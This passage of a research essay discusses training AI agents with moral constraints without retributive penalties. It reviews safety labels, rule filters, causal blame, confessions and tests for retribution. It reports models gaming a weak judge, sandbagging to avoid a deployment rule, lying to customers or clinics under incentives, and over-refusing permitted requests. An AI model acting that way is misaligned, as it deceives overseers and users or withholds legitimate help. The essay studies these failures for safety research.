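| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

If the reward model currently gives the first clip a probability p of winning, training minimises

−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p).

For a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when p is 0.75, which means a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, between the clips' scores. For a label of 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that the reward model will therefore prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety labels influence an uncertain model more strongly, but it does not guarantee that a large enough benefit could never outweigh a breach.

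To adapt this to the clinic case, a developer could ask raters whether each output tells the clinic something false. If both do, the questions end there and the label is 0.5, so remorse and tone can't affect it. But a pair in which one output fibs about urgency and the other lies about a drug allergy also gets 0.5, so the reward model learns to treat the two as equally bad.

A second version of DROPJ handles several rules by ranking them. The developer might rank hitting another car above hitting a pothole, and a pothole above driving on grass, with ordinary reasons such as speed at the bottom. Each reason k has a weight w_k between 0.5 and 1. The person picks a clip and names the most severe reason that applies, and the label is

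- w_k if they prefer the first clip
- 1 − w_k if they prefer the second
- 0.5 if they have no preference

Only the most severe reason sets the label, so a car that crashes while on the grass counts only as a crash. For booking agents, lies that endanger health could rank above lies about urgency. But because raters can again choose between two bad outputs, their judgments about desert can again affect the labels. If two agents both lie, a rater might prefer the one that grovels and give dishonesty as the reason. The developer could guard against this by accepting a rule as the reason only when one output breaks it and the other doesn't, or breaks it less seriously.

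In the version with one rule, Kazantzidis and colleagues collected 500 comparisons for each method and tested each resulting car ten times. The car trained with safety labels spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, whether those preferences allowed ties (p = 0.0215) or not (p = 0.0036). It also covered less track than the car trained on preferences with ties (p = 0.0058), because it slowed down for corners. Answering the safety questions took only slightly longer, an average of 7.9 seconds per pair compared with 7.1 for plain preferences without ties.

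Small changes to the weights changed the car's priorities. When potholes had a weight of 1 and grass 0.95, the car kept well clear of potholes even if that meant driving on the grass, and it did the reverse when the developers swapped the weights. Lowering the weight for one rule could also cause breaches of another. For example, a car with a lower weight for collisions sometimes got knocked into a pothole. Rules for a booking agent could interact too, since an agent with a weak rule against false claims might tell one lie and then need others to keep its story consistent.

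The method depends on people applying the rule correctly. When the researchers randomised 60% of the answers about pairs with two safe clips, the car still mostly stayed off the grass. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still partly worked with up to about 10% of those answers wrong, but failed beyond 15%. People seem to agree more about rules than about preferences. Two people judged the same 600 pairs, and among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those without one. However, both could skip unclear pairs, and it is much easier to see whether a car is on the grass than whether a claim is deceptive.

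### Feedback that gives a reason

Ranked labels still pass through a reward model, which may learn to trade a breach for some other benefit. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose a way to keep obligations outside the reward altogether. Their agent delivers packages in a simple grid world where people may be standing on a narrow bridge or drowning in the water below. It starts without any moral rules and learns them from a "moral judge", who can be a person or a program:

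1. The agent receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is drowning", and activates every rule that these facts trigger.
2. If two active rules conflict, the higher-ranked rule wins. If neither ranks higher, the agent picks one at random.
3. A filter removes every action that doesn't fit the remaining rules, and the agent chooses from what is left using its ordinary training.
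4. If the agent does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and why.
5. The agent adds this as a rule, if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had just been following.

Suppose a booking agent has learned only that it should look for the earliest slot when a patient is waiting. It lies to the clinic, and the judge says it should have told the truth because the clinic was relying on its answer. The agent adds this rule and ranks it above the first one. The next time a clinic relies on what it says, the filter removes the false claim from its options.

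The judge can't assign points in the message. An indignant judge and a calm one would send the same obligation with the same reason, so anger at the agent can't make the rule stronger. A judge could still teach a retributive rule about other people, such as that a patient who has cheated should get the latest available date. But the developer could read and delete that rule, which would be much harder if it were encoded in a reward model's weights.

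Baum and colleagues didn't test the design. Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It used separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people and predicting when a move would push somebody off the bridge. Over 100 episodes, a programmed judge taught the agent not to push people, to rescue them, and to put rescue first when the two duties conflicted. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package. Someone needed rescuing in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them every time. It pushed a person off the bridge in 44 episodes, all of them cases where the two duties conflicted.

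Dargasz compared this with an agent trained on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing. That agent also delivered every package, and it made all 874 required rescues without pushing anyone. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where people tended to fall in, and went there in advance. The reason-based agent pushed people because it followed rules about which duty came first, without considering whether a short delay would let it fulfil both.

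The drawbacks of a fixed ranking grew when Dargasz made the results of actions uncertain and started every episode with the two duties in conflict. With a 50% chance that a collision would push someone off the bridge, and a 10% chance at each step that the person in the water would drown, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed someone 456 times. When the risk of drowning rose to 30%, it completed only 413 rescues but still pushed someone 450 times. The judge didn't know these probabilities, and Dargasz argues that the ranking was reasonable given that. A judge who knew them might want to revise it.

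The judge also defined violations more broadly than the reward did. It counted any step along an occupied bridge as a violation, but the reward penalised only pushes, so the agent kept walking onto the bridge while people were there. Similarly, if training penalised only literal falsehoods, a booking agent could learn a rule against lying and still mislead clinics with technically true statements.

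For language models, listing the morally relevant facts may be the hardest part. The grid world labels a drowning person automatically, but a booking agent would have to work out from a conversation whether the clinic is relying on what the agent says. Human judges may also disagree about whether honesty ranks above speed, which would make the agent's ranking inconsistent. Baum and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

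### Penalising an agent for what it causes

Blame can also enter training as a calculation about causes, without anyone feeling indignant. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) uses the example of a camper in a dry forest. Camping at a safe spot earns 10 points, while camping at a more convenient but unsafe spot earns 20 and starts a forest fire. Any fire subtracts 100 points, and an arsonist will eventually burn the forest down if the camper doesn't. Safe camping therefore totals −90 and unsafe camping −80, so an ordinary agent learns to start the fire.

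Herlau's method penalizes the agent for a fire only to the extent that the agent is to blame. It first identifies the fire's causes, using a formal definition by Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some suitable change to the other circumstances. The arsonist will burn the forest whatever the camper does, but without the arsonist, the forest would have burned only because of the camper's unsafe campfire, so the campfire counts as a cause.

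The method then measures how much control the agent had over each cause:

blame = 1 − T(action) / T(longest delay)

T(action) is the expected number of steps until the cause occurs, given what the agent did, and T(longest delay) is the expected number if the agent had delayed it as long as possible. An act that brings about a cause in 1 step, when the agent could have delayed it for 100, has a blame of 0.99. The agent estimates these times from experience. At the end of each episode with a fire, the method multiplies the 100-point penalty by the largest blame for any of the fire's causes, and the agent learns from this adjusted reward in the usual way.

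In Herlau's experiment, the estimated blame was 0.989 for the agent's own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the arsonist's fire. Unsafe camping therefore earns 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, and safe camping earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Agents trained this way camped safely and averaged −90.008 on the original scale, while ordinary agents averaged −80. In a noisier version of the task, the estimated blame for the agent's own campfire fell to 0.741, but agents still learned to camp safely.

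This kind of blame differs greatly from desert because it does not depend on remorse, tone or character. But it requires a bad outcome, so the agent would receive no penalty for the harmless clinic lie unless the developer counted deceiving the clinic as a bad outcome in itself. The developer also has to supply the causal model and set the size of the full penalty. If raters' anger determined that size, the penalty would again reflect desert.

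The formula also doesn't reproduce a constraint on the agent's own conduct. It measures blame against what the agent could have done to delay the cause, even when the cause is another person's act. If the camper could easily have stopped the arsonist but didn't, the camper's blame for the arsonist's fire would be close to 1. If the developer counted each deception as a bad outcome, a booking agent that could prevent five lies by telling one would lose points for refusing. Baum and colleagues' filter would instead remove the false claim.

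### Explaining the rule to the model

All of these methods need someone to define the rule in a form that software can use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document written mainly for Claude and used in its training. The document favours good judgment over strict rules and explains the rules it keeps. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the text, want honesty to work almost like an absolute limit, although they don't include it among the formal "hard constraints". They say Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and they rule out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a present you dislike. This standard would therefore forbid the clinic lie even if it helped the patient and hurt nobody.

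A consequentialist would accept some of the reasons given for Claude's honesty rule. Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others, much as routine false claims of urgency would damage a clinic's triage. Other reasons given are that honesty is a core part of human ethics and a way of respecting people's ability to think for themselves. None of these reasons depends on what a liar deserves. The rule covers only sincere assertions, so Claude can play a character or write a one-sided essay on request. For the same reason, a patient would presumably be allowed to tick "urgent" if the clinic invited them to.

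The formal hard constraints, such as never helping to build biological weapons, resemble Nozick's side constraints. Askell and Carlsmith describe them as filters on what Claude may do, rather than considerations for it to weigh against others. The constraints restrict Claude's own actions and don't tell it to prevent similar actions by others. For instance, Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight of AI even to stop someone else from attacking with a biological weapon. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that this is unattractive in some cases, but accept it because it makes Claude more predictable.

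Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company now thinks that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways in order to handle new situations well. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model given this rule without an explanation might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then act that way in other areas.

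Unexplained penalties for lying could generalise badly in the same way. A model might learn that lying is wrong, that getting caught is dangerous, or that those who break rules should suffer. Explaining why lying is penalised could make the first lesson more likely, but Anthropic describes its view of how training generalises only as its current understanding. The approach would also have to cover how Claude responds to other people's wrongdoing. Askell and Carlsmith say that if a user asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill his sister, Claude should refuse and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation. Prevention can justify that wariness, but it could not justify giving him worse help with his tax return because he deserved it.

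### Rewarding admission separately

Penalties for lying create a further problem when the developer wants the agent to report its own lies. Suppose a booking agent earns 2 points for honest work and 5 for a lie that gets the patient seen sooner. A transcript check detects lies with probability 0.2. Raters deduct 7 points for a detected lie, 3 for the breach and 4 for desert, and they deduct the same 7 if the agent admits the lie. Denying the lie earns 5 − 0.2 × 7 = 3.6 points on average, while admitting it earns 5 − 7 = −2. The agent therefore scores highest by lying and denying it, even with the deduction for desert.

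The developer could reward truthful reports, but the reward would have to be large. An admission turns a 20% chance of the penalty into a certainty, so the reward has to exceed 80% of the penalty, which is 5.6 points with the surcharge and 2.4 without it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After the model answers a user, it receives a system message requesting a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, and nothing the model admits counts against it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to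 an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

The confession is useful only if it is accurate, and punishing the model for what it admits would encourage it to lie again. A retributivist might still find the lack of punishment outrageous.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its frontier models at the time, to make confessions and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour. Most of the failures to confess seemed to come from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a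 mistake.

A model might also learn to trick the judge that scores its confessions. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, such as 12 words and then 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting broken instructions as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

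Barak and colleagues think this happened because telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking the solution earns more reward on average. The model can then confess by pointing to exactly how it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. Even if a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, a true one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

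The same separation changes the booking agent's incentives. Suppose the developer drops the extra penalty for desert and gives 1 point for a truthful report, whether the agent admits a lie or reports honest work. The 3-point penalty still applies when the transcript check detects a lie, but an admission doesn't trigger it. The figures below assume that the judge recognises a false report and gives no points for it.

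| What the agent does | Penalty of 7, also charged on admission | Penalty of 3 on detection only, plus 1 for a truthful report |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Lies and denies it | 5 − 0.2 × 7 = 3.6 | 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.4 |
| Lies and admits it | 5 − 7 = −2 | 5 − 0.2 × 3 + 1 = 5.4 |

The agent now does best by lying and admitting it. Honest work earns the same reward for a truthful report, so the agent gains nothing by lying just to have something to confess. But lying still earns 2.4 points more than honest work. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

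To deter the lie itself, the expected penalty has to exceed the 3 points the agent gains by lying. With a detection rate of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 3 / 0.2 = 15. At a rate of 0.5, it would only need to exceed 6. If the check also wrongly flagged 5% of honest bookings, the threshold would rise to 3 / (0.2 − 0.05) = 20, since honest agents would sometimes be penalized too. These figures depend on the gain from lying and the accuracy of the check, not on how much a rater thinks the agent deserves to suffer. A penalty of 15 also makes it more important to keep admissions separate, because if the agent received it even after confessing, the reward for a truthful report would have to exceed 12 points.

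Confessions could help the developer find lies that the check misses and design a better check, which would allow a smaller penalty. They are not yet reliable enough to do this alone. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the report's questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In one of their later tests, models deliberately did badly to avoid a rule against deploying any model that scored above 50%. Training seemed to make confessions worse on this test, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying why. A booking agent could similarly report that its claim of urgency was false but leave out that it had chosen the clinic least likely to check.

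## Testing the trained model for lost constraints and remaining retribution

A filter can seem to work on the training data and still remove too much or too little. The model may lie or override people's consent when doing so brings some benefit if the filter removes too much. If it removes too little, the model may recommend suffering that benefits nobody, or give less help to users it judges undeserving. Detecting either problem requires testing the model's behavior, preferably by comparing models trained with and without the filter.

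### Signs of each failure

An over-filtered booking agent might still be honest when it has nothing to gain by lying. Its lost constraints would show when a false claim gets the patient seen sooner, or when the agent could free a slot by moving someone else's appointment without asking. A test therefore has to give the agent an incentive to break a constraint. It also has to rule out mistakes, because an agent that misreads a patient's notes can say something false without lying.

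*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models as customer-service agents for companies that would rather not give customers what they are owed. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. It then learns that the company wants to keep the money, but it is not told to lie. A false denial counts towards the deception rate only if the model answered the first question correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of cases.

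Explicit instructions changed the results a great deal. With distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases with the incentive alone and in 88% when told to lie. A developer looking for a lost constraint should use the incentive alone, because instructing the model to lie also tests its obedience.

A readiness to punish is one sign of remaining retribution. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the first player's earnings. The study compared 4,068 simulated observers, run on four language models, with 1,159 adults, and found that the models punished more often. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unfair and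 less as punishing required more points. The models punished a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 split, and the number of points required had less effect on their decisions.

Without hidden punishment, this isn't proof of retribution. The game also offered no response to unfairness except punishing or accepting it.

The other sign is withholding help. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. One has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use but has since stopped. The story equalises the medical effects of this history, so responsibility is the only obvious reason to prefer the other patient. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient with no such history. Models did so only 9.4% of the time when they reasoned before answering and 24.7% when they didn't,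 and most chose at random.

The models nevertheless held the patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did. In a related set of stories, their average rating of the patient's responsibility was 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42 for people. When a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, it usually wrote that the patient was responsible but that it would be unfair to base the choice on this. A developer who tested only a model's judgments could therefore find signs of retribution that never affect what it does.

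The two studies found opposite results on whether models are more punitive than people. They used different models, and only the kidney study offered a neutral option. Neither result predicts how a booking agent would treat a patient who once lied to a clinic, so the developer has to test that directly.

### Refusals that depend on wording

A model that declines to lie to the clinic may be following a rule against lying, or it may just favour inaction or answering "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that chatbots have both a bias towards inaction and a bias towards answering "no".

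Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people, a representative sample of the United States, and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, including some that set a moral rule against costs and benefits. In these, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule.

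The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models tended to answer "no" whichever decision it stood for. The third, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

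To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only its initial training on text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases, which suggests that chatbot training causes them. However, the comparison covers one family of models and doesn't show which part of that training is responsible. Training on human judgments is meant to teach constraints such as honesty, but it may also teach a habit of refusal that looks like a constraint.

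Suppose a developer asks a model whether the booking agent should tell the clinic that the case is urgent, and the model answers "no" 90% of the time. When the developer asks instead whether the agent should book without making that claim, the model answers "no" 40% of the time. The model's measured support for honesty is 90% under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average, 75%, is a better estimate than either.

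Omission bias needs a different check. In the original story, honesty only requires the agent to leave out a false claim. The developer could add a version in which the clinic's form arrives with "urgent" already ticked, so the agent has to untick it before submitting. A model that leaves the box alone in both versions is probably avoiding action, since a ticked box gives the clinic the same false information whoever ticked it.

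A model may also refuse anything that resembles rule-breaking. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models from seven families declined 75% of requests to help users get around rules that did not deserve to be obeyed, for example because they were unjust. To check for this, the developer can include the case where the clinic has invited agents to tick "urgent", so a constraint against deception gives the model no reason to refuse.

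Even the labels on the options can change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier test of whom a self-driving car should spare. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences of one small Llama 2 model almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, the model mostly chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Varying the labels and the order of the options should reveal this kind of artefact.

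Models can also miss changes in wording that do matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated cutting off an elder's beard to shame him at −2.94 and cutting it off to shave him at 0.48. A small version of GPT-4 rated the same two acts at −3.90 and −3.82. Across all the scenarios, ratings before and after the change correlated at 0.54 for people and 0.99 for this model.

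A test for retribution might change only one sentence, such as one in which the agent expresses regret. If the model overlooks that sentence, its judgments will appear unaffected by desert. Newer models may be less likely to miss it, but the developer should still ask the model afterwards whether the agent expressed regret.

### When a model replaces human raters

Developers sometimes use a language model instead of people to score outputs. Models can reproduce the biases behind human penalties, so this may not solve the problem of angry raters.

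*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a tendency to blame machines more than people for the same harm. In the first study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read a news report in which either the human driver or the automated system of a partly automated car caused a fatal crash. GPT-4 blamed the machine side more (d = 0.99), as Chinese participants had in an earlier experiment (d = 0.27), but GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

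The second study used four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. GPT-4 rated a driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's identical action. In case the models had seen these stories in training, the researchers wrote a new one for the third study, in which a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. All three groups of respondents blamed the machine side more than the human side.

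| Respondents | Blame, machine driver | Blame, human driver | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 259 people in China | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

GPT-4's d is about five times the human figure, but its actual difference in blame is only about twice as large. The gap in d is wider because GPT-4's answers varied much less than people's. A developer who used a model like this as a rater could mistake its bias for reliability, because repeated ratings would agree closely. Averaging more ratings wouldn't remove the bias.

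The questions in the first and third studies covered the automated system together with its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may have been for the company. In the second study, where the questions covered the car alone, GPT-4 rated it less responsible than a human driver in two of the four accidents. Chu and colleagues also point out that harsher judgments of machines might be justified, for instance because people may reasonably hold advanced technology to a higher standard. Both models are now old, and the studies covered only driving. Still, a model scoring an AI booking agent's lie might give it a lower score than the same lie from a human.

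Other errors could make a model rater too lenient. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) asked models to rate people's motives and character in stories such as one about a doctor who keeps quiet about a colleague's false insurance claims. The models were too charitable. A rater with this bias might assume that the booking agent lied only to help its patient.

Emotion can influence model raters too. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing negative emotions made models judge acts less acceptable, and positive emotions had the opposite effect. The changes reversed up to 20% of the models' binary judgments, while people showed no such systematic shift. A model rater might score the lie more harshly just because the patient in the transcript is furious about it.

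In the kidney study, most people chose to give the kidney to the patient with no history of harmful behaviour, while most models chose a lottery. Using models instead of people as raters would therefore reward choosing a lottery. That might remove some retribution from the training signal, but it would also impose a view of fairness that most of the human participants didn't share. The models' judgments of responsibility were closer than people's to ordinary ideas of culpability. The models held patients much less responsible if the patients had no way of knowing the health risks, whereas people's answers hardly changed.

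A new version of a model can judge differently from the last. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to push the man off the footbridge. GPT-4o never answered yes. The newer o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time and declined to answer another 33.1% of the time. They used only one wording, which asked for "yes" or "no", so the bias towards "no" may explain part of GPT-4o's result. Even so, a developer who upgrades a model rater could unintentionally change the constraints that other models learn from it.

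A general score for following moral rules wouldn't catch every such change. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that researchers had used with 1,675 Iranians. Both models followed moral rules in some scenarios and favoured the better outcome in others. A developer who cares about honesty towards clinics should therefore test for it directly rather than infer it from answers to trolley problems.

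### A test with matched scenarios

Matched scenarios differ in only one feature. To test for the constraint, the developer varies whether the agent breaches it and keeps the outcome fixed. In one version, the booking agent gets a slot for the next morning by falsely claiming urgency. In the other, it gets the same slot by asking about cancellations. Nobody is worse off in either version. The developer then has the model classify the agent's conduct as acceptable or unacceptable.

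To measure desert, the developer keeps the lie the same and changes one feature that should affect only desert: the liar's remorse, the luck of the outcome, or whether the liar is a human or an AI.

Each effect is the difference between the two versions in how often the model calls the conduct unacceptable. Suppose the model trained on unfiltered ratings objects to 74% of the lies and 12% of the honest bookings, so the effect of the breach is 0.62. The table compares this model with two trained on filtered ratings. All the numbers are invented.

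| Feature that changes | No filter | Selective filter | Blunt filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Remorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Luck | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Identity | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Average of remorse, luck and identity | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The selective filter removes nearly all of the effect of the desert features and leaves most of the effect of the breach. The blunt filter removes slightly more of the desert effect, but the resulting model objects to only 33% of the lies. A developer who checked only for retribution would choose the blunt filter and release a model that has mostly stopped objecting to lies.

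The fall from 0.62 to 0.58 may be due to chance. Suppose the developer collects 400 independent answers to each version, and the filtered model objects to 70% of the lies and 12% of the honest bookings. The standard error of the change is about 0.04, as large as the change. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.04 to a loss of about 0.12. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take roughly 6,000 answers to each version. Those answers would have to cover many different stories, because repeating one story mostly measures how the model responds to that story.

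A filter might also make the model less critical of everything. The developer can check for this by adding pairs that differ in a non-moral fault, such as a booking for the wrong date. If the effect of that fault falls as sharply as the effect of the breach, the model has probably lost more than a constraint against lying.

An average of 0.06 could also mean that a filter left the effect of remorse at 0.18 and removed the other two entirely. Both versions of the luck scenario should state the risk, because the model, like people, might overestimate it after a bad result.

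As the kidney study showed, a model's judgments may not match its choices, so the developer should repeat the test with the model as the agent. To test the constraint, the developer has the model fill in the clinic's form for a patient whose case isn't urgent. In one version, ticking "urgent" deceives the clinic, and in the other the clinic has invited agents to tick it. Ticking the box gets the patient the same slot in both versions. The developer measures the effect of the breach by how much less often the model ticks the box when doing so is deceptive.

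To test for remaining retribution, the developer can have the model handle a request for an ordinary appointment at the clinic from a patient who once lied. The developer varies whether he has apologised and records how often the model offers him the earliest slot. The request shouldn't depend on his word, because the model could then make a worse offer to guard against another lie. If the model offers the slot to 95% of patients who apologised and 70% of those who didn't, it is probably withholding help from people it treats as undeserving. Adding a third group with no history of lying would show whether patients who apologised are also offered the slot less often.

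### Which parts researchers have tried

Identity has received the most attention, including in the work on driverless cars. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, changing only gender and pronouns. The changes shifted judgments of fairness in six families of models. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, and found significant biases in every model. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that the identity of the person asking also affected the ratings of two models.

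The closest match for remorse is another part of the kidney study, which varied whether the patient stopped or continued the harmful behaviour after diagnosis. People judged patients who stopped about as responsible for the behaviour itself as those who continued, but much less responsible for being denied a kidney. The models showed much the same pattern. This resembles the difference the proposed test looks for, although a patient can stop without feeling remorse.

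The customer-service study varied whether the company owed the customer what they asked for, which is close to varying the breach. The company owed it in 64 of the 112 cases and didn't in the other 48, so the same refusal could be dishonest or correct. The study didn't hold the customer's outcome fixed the way the clinic test would.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks for judgments of responsibility and blame separately, because an excuse can reduce blame while the person remains responsible. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) separately asks models about blame and punishment in stories of negligence. Steering the models towards anger tended to raise both when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and reversed in others.

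*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* varies several features of self-driving car dilemmas at once and estimates the effect of each. One feature is whether the pedestrians were breaking the law. A preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians could reflect desert or support for traffic rules, and the clinic test would have to avoid that ambiguity.

Researchers have compared models before and after training for other purposes. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of one model to trace its biases, and the customer-service study found that further training aimed at honesty reduced lying in a few open-weight models. Neither study varied luck while holding the breach fixed, or compared models trained on the same human ratings with and without a filter for desert.
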